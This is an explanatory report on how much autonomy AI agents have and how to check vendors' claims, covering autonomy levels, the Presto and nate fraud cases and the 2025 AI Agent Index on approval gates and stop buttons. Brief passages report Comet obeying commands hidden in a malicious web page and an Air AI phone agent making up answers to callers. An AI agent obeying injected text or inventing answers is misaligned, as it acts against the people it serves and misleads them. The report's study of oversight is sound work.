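# How much autonomy deployed AI agents exercise, and how to check what is claimed

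## What is claimed about AI agents and what there is to check

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or making purchases. Most current agents connect a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to other software. Companies sell agents for customer service, programming, purchasing and office work. They claim both that the agents work without people and that people keep them under control. Either claim can be false, and investors, buyers and regulators act on both.

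Consider an invented case. An online shop buys a customer-service agent that its vendor advertises as "fully autonomous, with human oversight". The agent reads customers' messages, looks up orders, checks with the carrier where a parcel is, and pays refunds. For "fully autonomous" to be true, several things have to hold:

- Software writes the replies and starts the refunds. No employee of the vendor or of a contractor does it behind the screen.
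- A model chooses the steps to suit the message. If a fixed script matches keywords to stock answers, the shop has bought ordinary automation.
- Refunds go out without anyone at the shop approving them first.
- The agent settles the whole range of requests in the contract, disputed refunds included, and passes few of them to staff. The vendor has counted those handovers and can explain what it counted as one.

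"With human oversight" depends on a different set of facts:

- A particular employee sees what the agent has done, or is about to do, early enough to change the outcome.
- That employee has the authority to refuse, and a queue short enough to read each case.
- The refund limit sits in the payment system, which rejects anything larger. A written instruction telling the model to stay below €100 is much weaker, since the model may not follow it.
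- Someone has tried to reverse a wrong refund or restore a deleted order, and it worked.

The two lists conflict at the approval step. If every refund waits for an employee, the agent does not pay refunds autonomously. Chandrasekhar, Pedersen and Rodel likewise advise companies not to market an agent as autonomous in a function where it needs approval (*Agent Washing*, a March 2026 memorandum from the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton). The vendor could justify part of its claim by letting the agent pay refunds under €50 without review and holding larger ones for approval. That may be a sensible product, but the agent would still not be "fully" autonomous, and the buyer would need to know the €50 threshold, which the slogan omits.

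### Terms

A tool call is one action that an agent takes through a tool. In the example TechCentral.ie used to explain agents, a customer asks about a parcel, and the agent's software queries the logistics system and turns the answer into a sentence. A permission is what an agent is technically able and allowed to read, change, send or spend. A shop's agent might have permission to read every order but to refund no more than €100. An approval gate is a point where the agent must wait for a person's consent before it acts. Rollback means returning a system to its state before the agent acted, which can work well for a database with a recent backup but not for an email that a customer has already read. The developer is the company that builds the agent. The deployer is the company that puts it to use and sets its permissions, which here is the shop.

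There is no agreed minimum that a product must meet to be called an "agent". Chandrasekhar and colleagues call the word "unusually elastic", since companies use it both for a chatbot that makes a single request to another program and for a system that plans and acts across a whole company's software. Some vendors are stricter, though the two cited here have products to sell. In PYMNTS's *How to Recognize 'Agent Washing' Before AI Leaves You out to Dry*, Sagi Eliyahu, who runs the software company Tonkean, doubts that a product people can reach only through chat is an agent at all. Akhil Sahai of Kanverse.ai rules out any system that does not improve with experience. The shop's agent would probably fail Eliyahu's test but fit the looser usage that Chandrasekhar and colleagues describe, so the shop learns very little from the label. It would learn much more from a list of the tool calls the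 product can make, with those that wait for a person marked.

### Capability, autonomy and the five levels

Capability is what a model can do in a test, while autonomy is the degree to which a deployed agent decides and acts without human direction or review. News about capability is easily mistaken for news about autonomy. Benchmarks such as OSWorld, a set of 369 computer tasks, measure capability, and their scores don't show whether a clerk reviews the refunds that a shop's agent issues.

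*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. A strong model has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a simple agent that can only call a calculator has a lot if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. The same model can therefore have different levels of autonomy in different products. One shop could use it to suggest sentences to staff, another to prepare refunds for a clerk to approve, and a third to pay refunds itself.

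Their scale has five levels, and what defines each is the role left to the user.

| Level and user's role | What the user does | Control the user must have | Example, as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for single steps | The agent acts only on request or after approval | Microsoft Copilot, an assistant inside other software |
| L2, collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can edit its work | Taking over the task and handing it back | OpenAI's Operator, which uses websites |
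| L3, consultant | Gives preferences and feedback while the agent does most of the work | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | Google's Gemini Deep Research, which compiles reports |
| L4, approver | Supplies passwords, resolves failures, signs off consequential actions | Approval requests, on conditions the user can set | Devin, a programming agent from Cognition |
| L5, observer | Reads the activity log | An emergency off switch | The AI Scientist, a system for automating research |

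Feng and colleagues hold the model, tools, computer and request constant to show that the levels do not depend on the model. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At L1 the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At L2 the user and agent divide the work, and the user might keep the data analysis. At L3 the agent proposes a plan and revises it after the user comments. At L4 it displays the plan without inviting comments and stops only when it meets an obstacle such as a login screen. At L5 it delivers a finished report. L3 and L4 are the hardest levels to tell apart from outside, because both agents ask the user questions. An L3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while an L4 agent has already picked a format and asks only for approval.

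On this scale, a fully autonomous agent, as in the invented vendor's slogan, is at L5, where the user can only read the log and press the off switch. If the shop's staff can approve or refuse a refund, the agent is at L4 for refunds. Most people who read "with human oversight" in a brochure probably imagine something closer to L4 or L3 than to L5.

The scale leaves out what an agent can damage and how carefully the approver reads, both of which matter for checking claims. An agent that sorts holiday photographs and an agent that pays invoices can both be at L5. Feng and colleagues discuss stakes as a reason for choosing one level over another, and recommend L1 for high-stakes expert work, but a reader cannot infer the stakes from the level alone. They also list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of L4, and point out that if an L4 agent needs only a simple approval to do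 something dangerous, its risks are similar to those of an L5 agent.

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. In the shop, the user is the customer, and the clerk who approves the refund has no obvious place on the scale. When one agent hands work to another, the "approver" may itself be an AI agent, so an L4 rating does not guarantee that any human is involved. The scale also leaves out hidden workers, because a contractor who types the replies is not the user. A customer who sees instant answers and no request for input could mistake the product for L5 even though people are doing the work.

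The examples in the table also call for caution because Feng and colleagues placed them using public releases and demonstrations, in which the companies chose what to show. Their proposed test for assigning levels would improve on that. An evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then allows approvals, then consultation, and so on until the agent reaches a chosen score. The help it needed to reach that score sets its level. The test therefore measures the least help with which the agent can succeed. A deployer may give it more or less help than that, and only evidence from the deployment can show which.

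### Two gaps between claim and practice

A company overstates autonomy when it credits an agent with work that people or scripts do. US authorities have brought such cases over Presto's drive-through ordering system and the shopping app nate. It is not always clear whether a company has overstated. The Stack reported accusations that Builder.ai, a defunct company that sold AI-built apps, had human engineers do most of its work. The company had disclosed some human help by describing its process as a "human-assisted, AI powered assembly line", so the dispute was over how much of the work the engineers did.

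A company overstates oversight when the reviewer, the limit or the undo function exists only on paper. The shop's clerk may approve four hundred refunds an hour, too many to check. The €100 cap may be a line in the model's instructions, with nothing to enforce it. The backup may never have been used to restore anything. Chandrasekhar and colleagues give a similar warning against presenting an agent's deployment as more mature, controlled or predictable than it is. They are concerned with what a company fails to disclose to investors, but a false sense of control can do as much harm to a buyer who never reads a securities filing.

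The two gaps benefit and harm different people. A vendor that overstates autonomy can charge more and raise money at a higher valuation. Its investors think it can add customers without adding staff, but if it relies on hidden workers, its wage bill rises with every order. Its buyers pay for a system that adapts but may get one that follows a script. Its users may type things into a chat window that they would not have told a human stranger. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has treated exaggerated AI claims mainly as a problem of misled investors. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the SEC began in 2024 with cases against investment advisers under existing anti-fraud provisions, and private plaintiffs have filed several securities suits on similar theories in 2026.

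A developer can win over a cautious buyer by overstating the oversight of its agent. A deployer can do the same to satisfy its own risk managers, or a regulator, without paying for reviewers who have enough time to check the agent's work. A buyer who believes that the agent's actions can be undone grants it wider permissions, and a regulator who believes that a person reviews those actions counts the review as a safeguard. When the safeguard fails, users bear the loss, and investors may share it.

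A company can downplay the role of its human staff to investors while emphasizing it to regulators. Anyone who has both sets of statements can compare them, which makes the claims easier to check. Finding people behind a product does not prove oversight. A worker who types answers to meet a quota is doing the agent's job, and nobody may be checking that worker or the software.

The claim that an agent "assists with analysis" is too vague to disprove. Chandrasekhar and colleagues note that a customer, a journalist or a plaintiff can compare a more specific claim, such as that an agent "reviews contracts" or "executes trades", with its failure rates and the amount of human involvement. They advise companies to have test results, deployment records, defined limits on the product's scope and written rules for human review before making such a claim. Outsiders may still not be able to trust the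 evidence a company shows them. Tim Sanders, who heads research at the software marketplace G2, told CIO Dive that he had a hard time relying on vendors' reliability figures, because products that work in the laboratory meet messier conditions outside it.

### Agent washing and the figure of 130

Agent washing means presenting a product as an autonomous agent when it is a script, a chatbot or human labour. The term comes from the older "AI washing". The consultancy Gartner was using it by spring 2025, in a report that Vivun's *Innovation Insight for the AI Agent Platform Landscape* quotes. Gartner's definition covers the relabelling of existing assistants, chatbots and office automation. Chandrasekhar and colleagues use a broader definition that adds human work presented as autonomous, inflated reliability or business results, and undisclosed risks, so it also covers part of the second gap.

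Relabelling is easiest to judge where someone has spelled out what autonomy would require in a particular field. Gartner (2026) did so in May for supply chain planning, the work of deciding what to make, store and ship. It said an autonomous system would generate plans, select the best one and carry it out without human intervention. Its analyst Jan Snoeckx thought most products had not reached that point, and that most of their "agentic" features interpreted queries, made recommendations or held conversations. He warned that buyers who miss the difference risk misdirecting their spending and depending on one supplier for a long time.

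The most quoted number also comes from Gartner (2025), which estimated in a June press release that only about 130 of the "thousands" of agentic AI vendors were real. The release doesn't list the 130, give criteria for "real" or explain how the analysts counted, and it refers readers to a report for paying clients. It includes a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but the poll was about how much their organisations had invested in agents, not about vendors. "Thousands" is also too vague to yield a percentage, since 130 is 6.5% of 2,000 vendors but 2.6% of 5,000. Part of the reasoning is now dated because the analyst Anushree Verma based it on the immaturity of mid-2025 models. The figure is good evidence that Gartner thought relabelling was the norm at that time, but a buyer cannot use it to estimate the odds that a particular product is genuine.

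Gartner's surveys have a clearer basis, though they cover buyers, not vendors. In May and June 2025 it asked 360 managers of business software at organisations with at least 250 employees about agents that need no human oversight. Only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying them (Gartner, 2025), and that figure includes those who were only considering them. A later survey, in Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*, found that 17% of organisations had deployed agents of any kind, mostly for narrow purposes.

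Others who repeated the estimate of 130 made it sound more certain. ITPro reported 130 "real" products instead of 130 vendors and attributed the number to a study. The two counts can differ, because one vendor may sell several products or none that qualify. OneReach.ai, which sells an agent platform, quotes the estimate on a marketing page, *Complimentary Gartner Report*, as a reason to choose suppliers carefully, and lists itself there as an example of one of five kinds of provider. The page ends with Gartner's standard notice that its publications are opinions and "should not be construed as statements of fact".

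## Company records opened by regulators and prosecutors

Outsiders can watch an agent answer a customer, but they cannot see the company's payroll, its contracts with call centres or its executives' messages to each other. Authorities investigating a company can demand these records, and they publish parts of them when they bring a case. US authorities have done this under ordinary laws against securities fraud and deceptive marketing. Presto's case is the best documented, because the company settled and the regulator published detailed findings.

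### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation earned most of its revenue from tablets for paying at restaurant tables until around 2021. It then moved into AI, while preparing to go public, with Presto Voice, which took spoken orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC (2025) described how the product worked in a January order against the company.

Until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on technology supplied by Hi Auto and served Presto's largest customer. Presto then began installing its own system for other customers. In the original version of that system, speech recognition software converted the driver's words to text and displayed them to an off-site worker in a country such as the Philippines or India. The worker entered the order, and the software converted the confirmation to audio for the driver. The system could not process an order without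 the worker. In June 2023, Presto began piloting a version that could complete some orders without a worker, but off-site workers still entered about 70% of orders until at least December 2023.

Presto told investors in five registration statements, filed between October 2022 and May 2023, that its product eliminated "human order taking". In investor presentations, it reported "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer, and in the January 2023 presentation it also claimed "non-intervention" rates consistently above 95%. Presto used the two terms interchangeably and counted only interventions by restaurant staff for both. If a worker in the Philippines entered the whole order and nobody at the restaurant had to take over, Presto counted the order as automated.

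The rates for the largest customer came from Hi Auto, and Presto had not verified them. Presto's executives understood that people supported Hi Auto's system to some extent, but the company did not know in detail how much. The SEC's findings therefore show how much human work went into Presto's own system, but not how much went into its supplier's.

Presto's executives knew the wording was a problem. In October 2022 one of them told colleagues not to use "automation rate" with customers because it "infers no supervision which isn't true". The group then discussed whether "intervention rate" or another term would be better. In January 2023 another executive objected that Presto was telling investors its AI was more than 95% accurate "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". Several other senior executives raised similar concerns. An analyst who covered the company's stock had taken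 the published rates to mean that no human of any kind was involved.

Presto corrected the record in three filings, and only after it learned that the SEC was investigating. In October 2023 it disclosed that off-site workers entered and corrected orders. In November it said that more than 70% of orders needed these workers. In December it explained that the 70% applied only to the few restaurants with the pilot version, and that the figure was 100% at most locations. The November filing had therefore made the product look more automated than it was at most restaurants. In December Presto also reported that its own system's non-intervention rate averaged 85% and reached 95% or more at only some restaurants. By then, the advertised rate was too high even by Presto's own definition.

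A rate that counts only restaurant staff is useful to a restaurant manager, who wants to know how often an employee has to leave the kitchen to take an order and may not care about workers typing abroad. Those workers matter a great deal to an investor who expects the company to grow without hiring. Presto could have published this rate alongside one that included the workers abroad, with a sentence explaining each.

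### One hundred orders under different definitions

An intervention rate is the share of tasks in which a person steps in. Presto instead reported the share in which nobody did. Either figure means little unless the company defines "person" and "steps in".

If restaurant staff had to take over five of 100 drive-through orders, Presto's method would put the share completed without intervention at 95%, matching the rate it advertised. But with the original version of its system, off-site workers would have entered all 100 orders. Counting their work as intervention would reduce the share to 0%.

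With the pilot version, restaurant staff intervened in five of the 100 orders, so Presto's method again gives 95%. Off-site workers entered about 70 of the orders, and counting their work as intervention too lowers the figure to about 30%. The share completed without anyone's help could be as low as about 25%, if all five staff interventions were among the other 30 orders.

| What counts as an intervention | Original version: orders without one | Pilot version: orders without one |
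|---|---|---|
| Restaurant staff take over, at the advertised rate | 95% | 95% |
| Restaurant staff take over, at the average disclosed in December 2023 | 85% | 85% |
| An off-site worker enters the order | 0% | 30% |
| Either happens, at the advertised rate | 0% | 25% to 30% |
| Either happens, at the December 2023 average | 0% | 15% to 30% |

Presto reported the 85% as an average across its own system, so applying it to each version separately is a simplification. The 95% for the pilot version is also an assumption.

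"Steps in", like "person", can be defined broadly or narrowly. Suppose an off-site worker had read each of the 30 orders that the pilot software entered and had corrected none of them. A company that counts only typing as stepping in would report that no one stepped in on 30% of orders, and one that counts any review would report 0%. The SEC found that the pilot version completed some orders without human support, so 0% would be wrong for Presto. For a product with a reviewer on every task, though, both figures would be arithmetically correct. Companies that run self-driving vehicles with remote operators face the same choice about what to count.

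### The nate shopping app

The app nate was supposed to complete online purchases for its users. When a user found a pair of shoes on a retailer's website and pressed a button, nate would pick the size, enter the billing and delivery details and confirm the purchase. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $42 million from investors. In April 2025 the SEC sued him for fraud and federal prosecutors in New York indicted him. He has pleaded not guilty, and the account below is based on the authorities' allegations.

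According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an employee of one investor asked Saniger in February 2020 about nate's "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". Saniger answered that the success rate for "the automation piece only" would be 93% to 97% if nate's users were representative of the whole world, and was above 99% for its target audience. The SEC alleges that people, including contract workers overseas, were then completing virtually every order by hand. The investor invested $4 million about five weeks later.

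Saniger's answer relied on two practices that a buyer may meet elsewhere. First, Saniger left out orders that failed because a credit card was declined or an item was out of stock. Such exclusions can be reasonable, but they raise the success rate. If 20 of 100 orders fail for those reasons and 72 of the other 80 succeed, the success rate is 72% of all orders but 90% of those that remain. Second, Saniger answered a question about human involvement with a success rate. If contractors complete 97 of 100 purchases by hand, the success rate is 97% and the automation rate is zero. Presto's accuracy figures had the same weakness, and one of its executives had said in January 2022 that accuracy could reach 95% or more "with humans".

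The company measured its own automation rate. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York put the actual rate at "effectively zero percent" while nate was claiming to use AI (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). Prosecutors say that hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines made the purchases, and that Saniger restricted access to an "automation rate dashboard" and told employees to keep the rate secret, partly on the grounds that it was a trade secret. The SEC alleges that an employee confirmed to him on Slack in June 2021 that the rate was "essentially zero". That month, nate closed a funding round of about $34 million and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares.

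In the autumn of 2021, nate began using bots, which completed a significant portion of purchases without manual work. According to the SEC, these bots were much simpler than the AI Saniger had described to investors and could buy only from websites on which engineers had specifically trained them. Saniger had told early investors that bots crash whenever a shop adds a product or changes its design. Once it used bots, nate could truthfully have said that no person handled certain orders, but not that AI was working out how to shop on an unfamiliar site, which was what Saniger had pitched to investors.

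*The First Real Test* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes where both cases stood in June 2026. Saniger was free on a $250,000 bond. In the criminal case, pretrial motions were due in September and a status conference was set for 5 November. The civil case had moved more slowly because the SEC had to serve him in Spain, and the initial conference was set for 26 June. Quinn Emanuel calls this the first case over AI disclosures to head for trial instead of a settlement.

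### Why a demonstration is weak evidence

The fund whose employee had asked about the failure rate also tried the product before investing. Saniger arranged for the employee to buy something through the app, and the purchase appeared to succeed. The SEC alleges that he required engineers to be on standby during demonstrations so that test purchases would go through. He also gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could promptly complete any orders those investors later placed on their own.

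Even without such preparation, a completed purchase would have been little evidence of automation. Suppose that an AI agent and a hidden worker would each complete 97% of test purchases. A success is then equally likely whichever one is making the purchases, so an investor who thought the odds were even before the test should still think so after it. To tell the two apart, a test has to measure something on which software and people differ.

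One possible test is speed. Saniger told another investor that an average order took ten seconds, and manual purchases would have taken much longer. Another is volume, since a few workers can handle one investor's order but not a thousand arriving at once. The tester would have to choose the time and the tasks and, given the VIP list, use an account that the company does not recognise. These tests can still miss a well-staffed operation, or one that uses software for easy orders and people for the rest, so the tester also needs the records of individual orders.

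Staged demonstrations are older than AI agents. Quinn Emanuel compares nate with Nikola, a maker of electric and hydrogen vehicles, whose promotional video seemed to show a prototype driving along a road. The SEC said it was rolling downhill. Nikola paid $125 million to settle without admitting or denying the findings. Viewers of that video could have asked to see the vehicle climb a hill, but no request that simple would test an agent on a website, because a typed reply looks the same whether a person or software wrote it.

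### Air AI, Growth Cave and work left to the customer

Presto and, allegedly, nate used human workers whom investors did not know about. In two other cases, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that buyers had to do the work themselves.

Air AI sold business coaching, software and licences to resell its "conversational AI", which was meant to replace sales and customer service staff on the phone. The FTC sued the company in August 2025. Its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) quotes the company's claims that the software could "autonomously take actions across 5,000 plus applications" and needed "zero management". The FTC alleged that the software often could not place a call, schedule an appointment, record an email address or answer questions accurately, and that to get it working at all, buyers had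 to write answers in advance to every potential question. Under the online shop's checklist, those answers count as a script, which the shop would have had to write itself.

One licence holder spent months building a test agent for a construction company to answer questions about a few floor plans and book meetings. It read aloud parts of the script that were not meant to be spoken, hung up moments after people answered and had trouble transcribing basic details. When callers asked something he had not prepared for, it made up an answer. So the product needed a script but failed to follow it. This account comes from one customer, and the FTC gave no failure rate for the software as a whole.

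Much of the case concerned not autonomy but promises of large earnings and of refunds that buyers rarely received, on purchases that cost up to $100,000. The FTC announced a settlement in March 2026. The proposed order bans Air AI and its operators from selling business opportunities and from making false claims about any goods or services. It includes an $18 million judgment, largely suspended because the defendants could not pay, and requires them to pay $50,000. Because the case settled, no court had to decide how autonomous the software was.

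In January 2026 the FTC resolved a similar case against Growth Cave, which sold software for setting up and running online courses. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026), a law firm's summary, quotes the claim that the software would "automate nearly 100% of the process". According to the FTC, users had to upload their own advertisements, set appointments and write the messages to potential customers. A figure such as "nearly 100%" depends on how one divides the process into steps and whether difficult steps count for more than easy ones. The provision that DLA Piper discusses from the proposed orders bars misleading claims that AI will make a product more profitable, effective or efficient, but it includes no method for calculating the share of work automated.

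The SEC has also looked at code. In a complaint against a man who had promised investors AI-based trading bots, it alleged that the bots' code, "to the extent they functioned at all", contained no AI functionality, according to the cryptocurrency news site CoinGeek. He had also used only about 3% of the investors' money for trading, so the case was as much about alleged theft as about overstated automation.

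### What the records had that outsiders lacked

One investor asked nate directly about human involvement, and Presto's analyst read the company's filings, but both outsiders depended on figures that the companies had defined and chosen to release. The authorities had three kinds of record that are harder to embellish.

Internal measurements came closest to showing directly how much the agents did on their own. If nate's dashboard displayed what prosecutors say it did, a few minutes looking at it would have been more informative than any number of demonstrations. Disclosing an overall automation rate reveals little to competitors about how to build the product, even if the company has real trade secrets. Buyers therefore have good reason to doubt an advertised rate when the vendor refuses to show how it was calculated.

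Staffing records offer a check that does not depend on the company's definition of "intervention". Suppose an app handles 1,000 purchases a day and a worker needs six minutes for each. If software completes 97% of them, workers must make the other 30, which takes three hours. If it completes none, they need 100 hours, or between 12 and 13 eight-hour shifts. A payroll with hundreds of purchasing assistants is hard to reconcile with the 97% rate unless the app handles far more purchases or the workers have other duties. According to Quinn Emanuel, Saniger allegedly offered an explanation of that sort after a press report in 2022, saying the workers were needed only for payment risk, labelling data, training and "edge cases". An auditor would need time sheets as well as headcounts to test that explanation.

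Internal messages show how a company's own employees understood its public claims. Presto's executives discussed the ambiguity of "automation rate" while the company was still publishing such rates, which makes an innocent misunderstanding less plausible. But readers see only the messages the SEC chose to quote, without their full context. A lack of damaging messages would not prove much either. The SEC alleges that Saniger told nate's automation engineers not to discuss the state of the AI with other employees, so most of the staff could have written honest messages that were wrong.

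### Late evidence from extreme cases

These records took years to come out. Saniger gave his answer about the failure rate in February 2020, the news site The Information cast doubt on nate's AI in June 2022, and the charges followed in April 2025. By then nate had been closed for more than two years and its investors had lost nearly all their money. Presto's misleading statements began in November 2021, and the SEC's order came more than three years later. Such evidence can settle what a product was like in 2021 or 2022, but it is almost no help in judging what current agents can do, because a company that needed people to enter every order then might need very few now.

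The published cases are also extreme. Nate allegedly claimed more than 90% automation when the true rate was near zero, and Presto claimed to have eliminated a job that its workers were doing on every order. A vendor that reports 90% when a fair count would give 75% could mislead many more buyers, but investigators would find it harder to show that the statement was false and that it mattered. Investigators also pursue AI companies over other matters. The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), a settled case filed in August 2026 against an AI start-up, concerned projected revenue, valuation and customer demand. A handful of cases can't establish what share of vendors exaggerate, and a vendor's absence from them doesn't mean that anyone has checked its claims.

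Settlements limit the evidence further. Presto neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings, which bind nobody else. It had reasons to settle whether or not they were accurate, since a contested case would have been expensive and the SEC (2025) imposed no civil penalty, citing Presto's cooperation and remedial efforts. The findings on staffing are still fairly safe, because Presto had already disclosed the main figures in its own filings. The severity of a sanction is a poor guide to how much human work a product concealed. The law firm White & Case, in *Evolution of AI washing enforcement*, noted how differently the authorities treated Saniger four months later over similar alleged conduct. Presto's case required only negligence, while Saniger faces criminal charges that each carry up to 20 years in prison.

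In all of these cases, companies overstated autonomy, and none involved a company inventing a human reviewer or an approval gate. One likely reason is that paying hidden workers leaves a trail of contracts, time sheets and invoices, whereas a reviewer who approves everything without reading it leaves a record that looks much like real oversight.

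## What developers publish about their agents

Developers publish help pages, demonstration videos, security pages and, for a few agents, reports on safety tests. These publications also describe approval gates and stop buttons. Unlike the records in the fraud cases, they cover products on sale now, and anyone can read them.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what developers had published about 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. Researchers at Cambridge, MIT, Harvard Law School, Stanford and elsewhere compiled it.

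### How the researchers compiled the Index

The researchers used AI research tools to list 95 candidates, then checked the list against others and with two experts on Chinese products. To qualify, an agent had to make at least three tool calls on its own, be able to change things on a computer, handle loosely worded tasks and reach at least L2 on Feng and colleagues' scale. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and general-purpose, which excludes single-purpose products such as Presto's drive-through ordering system. It needed either wide public interest or a developer that was prominent in the field or worth at least $1 billion. These rules left 12 chat agents, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise agents, which automate office work.

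Each agent has 45 fields, for a total of 1,350. Seven authors filled them in, each taking the same fields for every agent to keep the entries consistent. A second annotator reviewed every entry, and the team discussed the 37 entries on which annotators disagreed. The team used only public information. They opened accounts and looked at the interfaces where they could, but ran no experiments. For open-source agents, they read the documentation but not the code.

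On 12 December 2025 the team sent companies their draft entries and gave them until 11 January to send corrections. About 23% responded, but only 4 of 30 gave substantive comments. Some companies may not have replied because of the holidays, and a company's silence doesn't mean that it agreed with its entry. The team used the comments but kept the correspondence confidential, so readers cannot tell which entries changed in response.

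### Autonomy by type of agent

Staufer and colleagues place chat agents mostly at L1 to L3, because they usually carry out one set of actions and then wait for the user's next message. Browser agents, which click and type on websites, operate at L4 to L5. Enterprise agents are rated L1 to L2 while an employee designs them on a visual canvas, but once deployed they often run at L3 to L5, started by an event such as a new email. In the AI Agent Index's *Glean Agents*, for example, the annotators rated the finished agent L5 because it did all the planning and execution and they saw no way to add an approval step. A buyer who watches a demonstration of the design screen sees an employee in control of every step, and may not realise that this control ends when the agent goes live.

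These ranges are loose. ChatGPT Agent counts as a chat agent but is rated L2 to L4. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ranges from L1 in a planning mode to L4 when the user turns on automatic approval. The documentation can therefore show how much autonomy a product allows, but not which setting its customers use.

Some ratings also rest on little evidence. Perplexity's browser agent Comet is rated L4 to L5 because the annotator had never seen it ask for approval and so could not choose between the two levels. Staufer and colleagues write that Comet gives users no way to be involved while it works, but the AI Agent Index's *Comet* records that the user can pause or stop it at any time. Both statements can be true if "involved" means steering, since even an L5 user can stop the agent.

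None of the 45 fields records whether the developer's employees or contractors do part of the work, so a high rating does not rule out hidden labour.

### Approval, monitoring and stopping

Three command-line agents ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands. Four browser agents ask only at riskier steps, such as logging in or paying. Five of the 30 agents offer a "watch mode", which lets the user follow critical actions live.

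Ten agents show a detailed trace of their actions along with the model's reasoning. Another six show a summary of the reasoning without a detailed record of tool calls. In the example of the online shop's refund agent, a summary might read "checked the order and refunded the customer", while a trace would give the amount and the account. Twelve agents offer no usage monitoring, or only notify users who reach their usage limit. For many enterprise agents, Staufer and colleagues could not tell whether customers can monitor individual runs.

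Twenty agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n have no documented way, even though all four run autonomously. Some enterprise platforms only let users stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. A shop on such a platform would have to suspend its whole customer service to stop one faulty refund process, and staff might hesitate to do so.

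### Safety tests and system cards

Eight of the Index's 45 fields concern safety, which makes 240 safety fields across the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them, or 56%. The share was 66% for enterprise agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Across all categories 227 fields were empty, so only 92 of the 1,110 fields outside safety were empty, or 8%. Developers of 25 agents published no results from internal safety tests, and Staufer and colleagues found no information on outside testing for 23 agents.

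These counts come from the latest version of the paper, from May 2026, but older ones are still in circulation. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a press release from February 2026, listed 198 empty fields instead of 227. It also ranked browser agents as the worst category, at 64%, followed by enterprise agents at 63%. The revision reversed that order, so the difference between them is too small to rely on.

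The total of 135 can mislead when used as a score, because one of the eight fields is for known incidents and stays empty if nothing has gone wrong. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, and its incidents field includes its use in a cyber-espionage campaign. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* lacks only the incidents field, because the annotators found no incidents. Another field is for benchmark results, which may concern only capability.

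A system card is a report in which a developer describes a system's tests, risks and safeguards. Most cover a model, but an agent's behavior also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. Staufer and colleagues count four agent-specific cards, for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The count is generous. In a case study, they mention only the cards for ChatGPT Agent and Gemini. Their sample entry for Claude Code cites a section on agentic misuse in the card for its underlying model, Opus 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is not among the 30 products listed on the website of the AI Agent Index. According to the website, 13 agents operate at "frontier levels of autonomy", and only four of these disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

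OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a product that combines web research, a remote browser and a terminal with limited network access. The tests listed in the Index cover forbidden requests, prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the agent reads), biological and chemical risks, hacking and "autonomy". As a precaution, OpenAI treated the agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

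The "autonomy" tests had the agent reproduce research papers, fix software and answer interview questions for research engineers. These tests measure capability, so even the most detailed kind of card may leave out the facts needed to check a claim of full autonomy.

### ChatGPT Agent, Comet and Breeze

Staufer and colleagues compare one agent from each category. Their case studies and the Index entries give this picture as of December 2025:

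| | ChatGPT Agent | Perplexity Comet | HubSpot Breeze Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Chat | Browser | Enterprise builder |
| Autonomy | L2 to L4 | L4 to L5 | L1 to L3 in design, L5 when triggered automatically |
| Approval | Needed at checkout and other sensitive steps | Proceeds without it once started | On by default, but automatically triggered agents can run without it |
| Stopping | At any time | At any time | No method documented |
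| Where it acts | A virtual computer hosted by OpenAI | The user's browser, with no sandbox documented | Mainly the customer's databases and business tools |
| Safety tests | Agent-specific system card, outside biology tests by SecureBio | No results published | A penetration test, without results |

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. In a penetration test, hired experts try to break into a system.

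OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* told users "you're always in control" and promised that the agent would ask permission before "actions of consequence". The documentation supports this with specific features, including confirmations and a watch mode. But OpenAI decides which actions are consequential, and the Index did not test whether the agent always asks. An employer would also have trouble checking, because the compliance logs for business customers include the conversations but not the agent's individual actions, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*.

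Comet has the highest autonomy in the Index, and Perplexity has published very little about its safety. The company has published research on defending browser agents against prompt injection, but no test results for Comet. In 2025 security researchers found that text on a malicious web page could make Comet carry out commands. *Perplexity Comet Agent Security Risks*, a rating by the security company Adversa AI available in August 2026, found no documented approval step for individual actions in the default consumer version.

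In *Build your AI team* (2025), HubSpot advertised Breeze by contrasting it with AI tools that "need constant supervision". But approval is on by default when a customer creates an agent. Both can be true because the customer decides how much supervision to keep.

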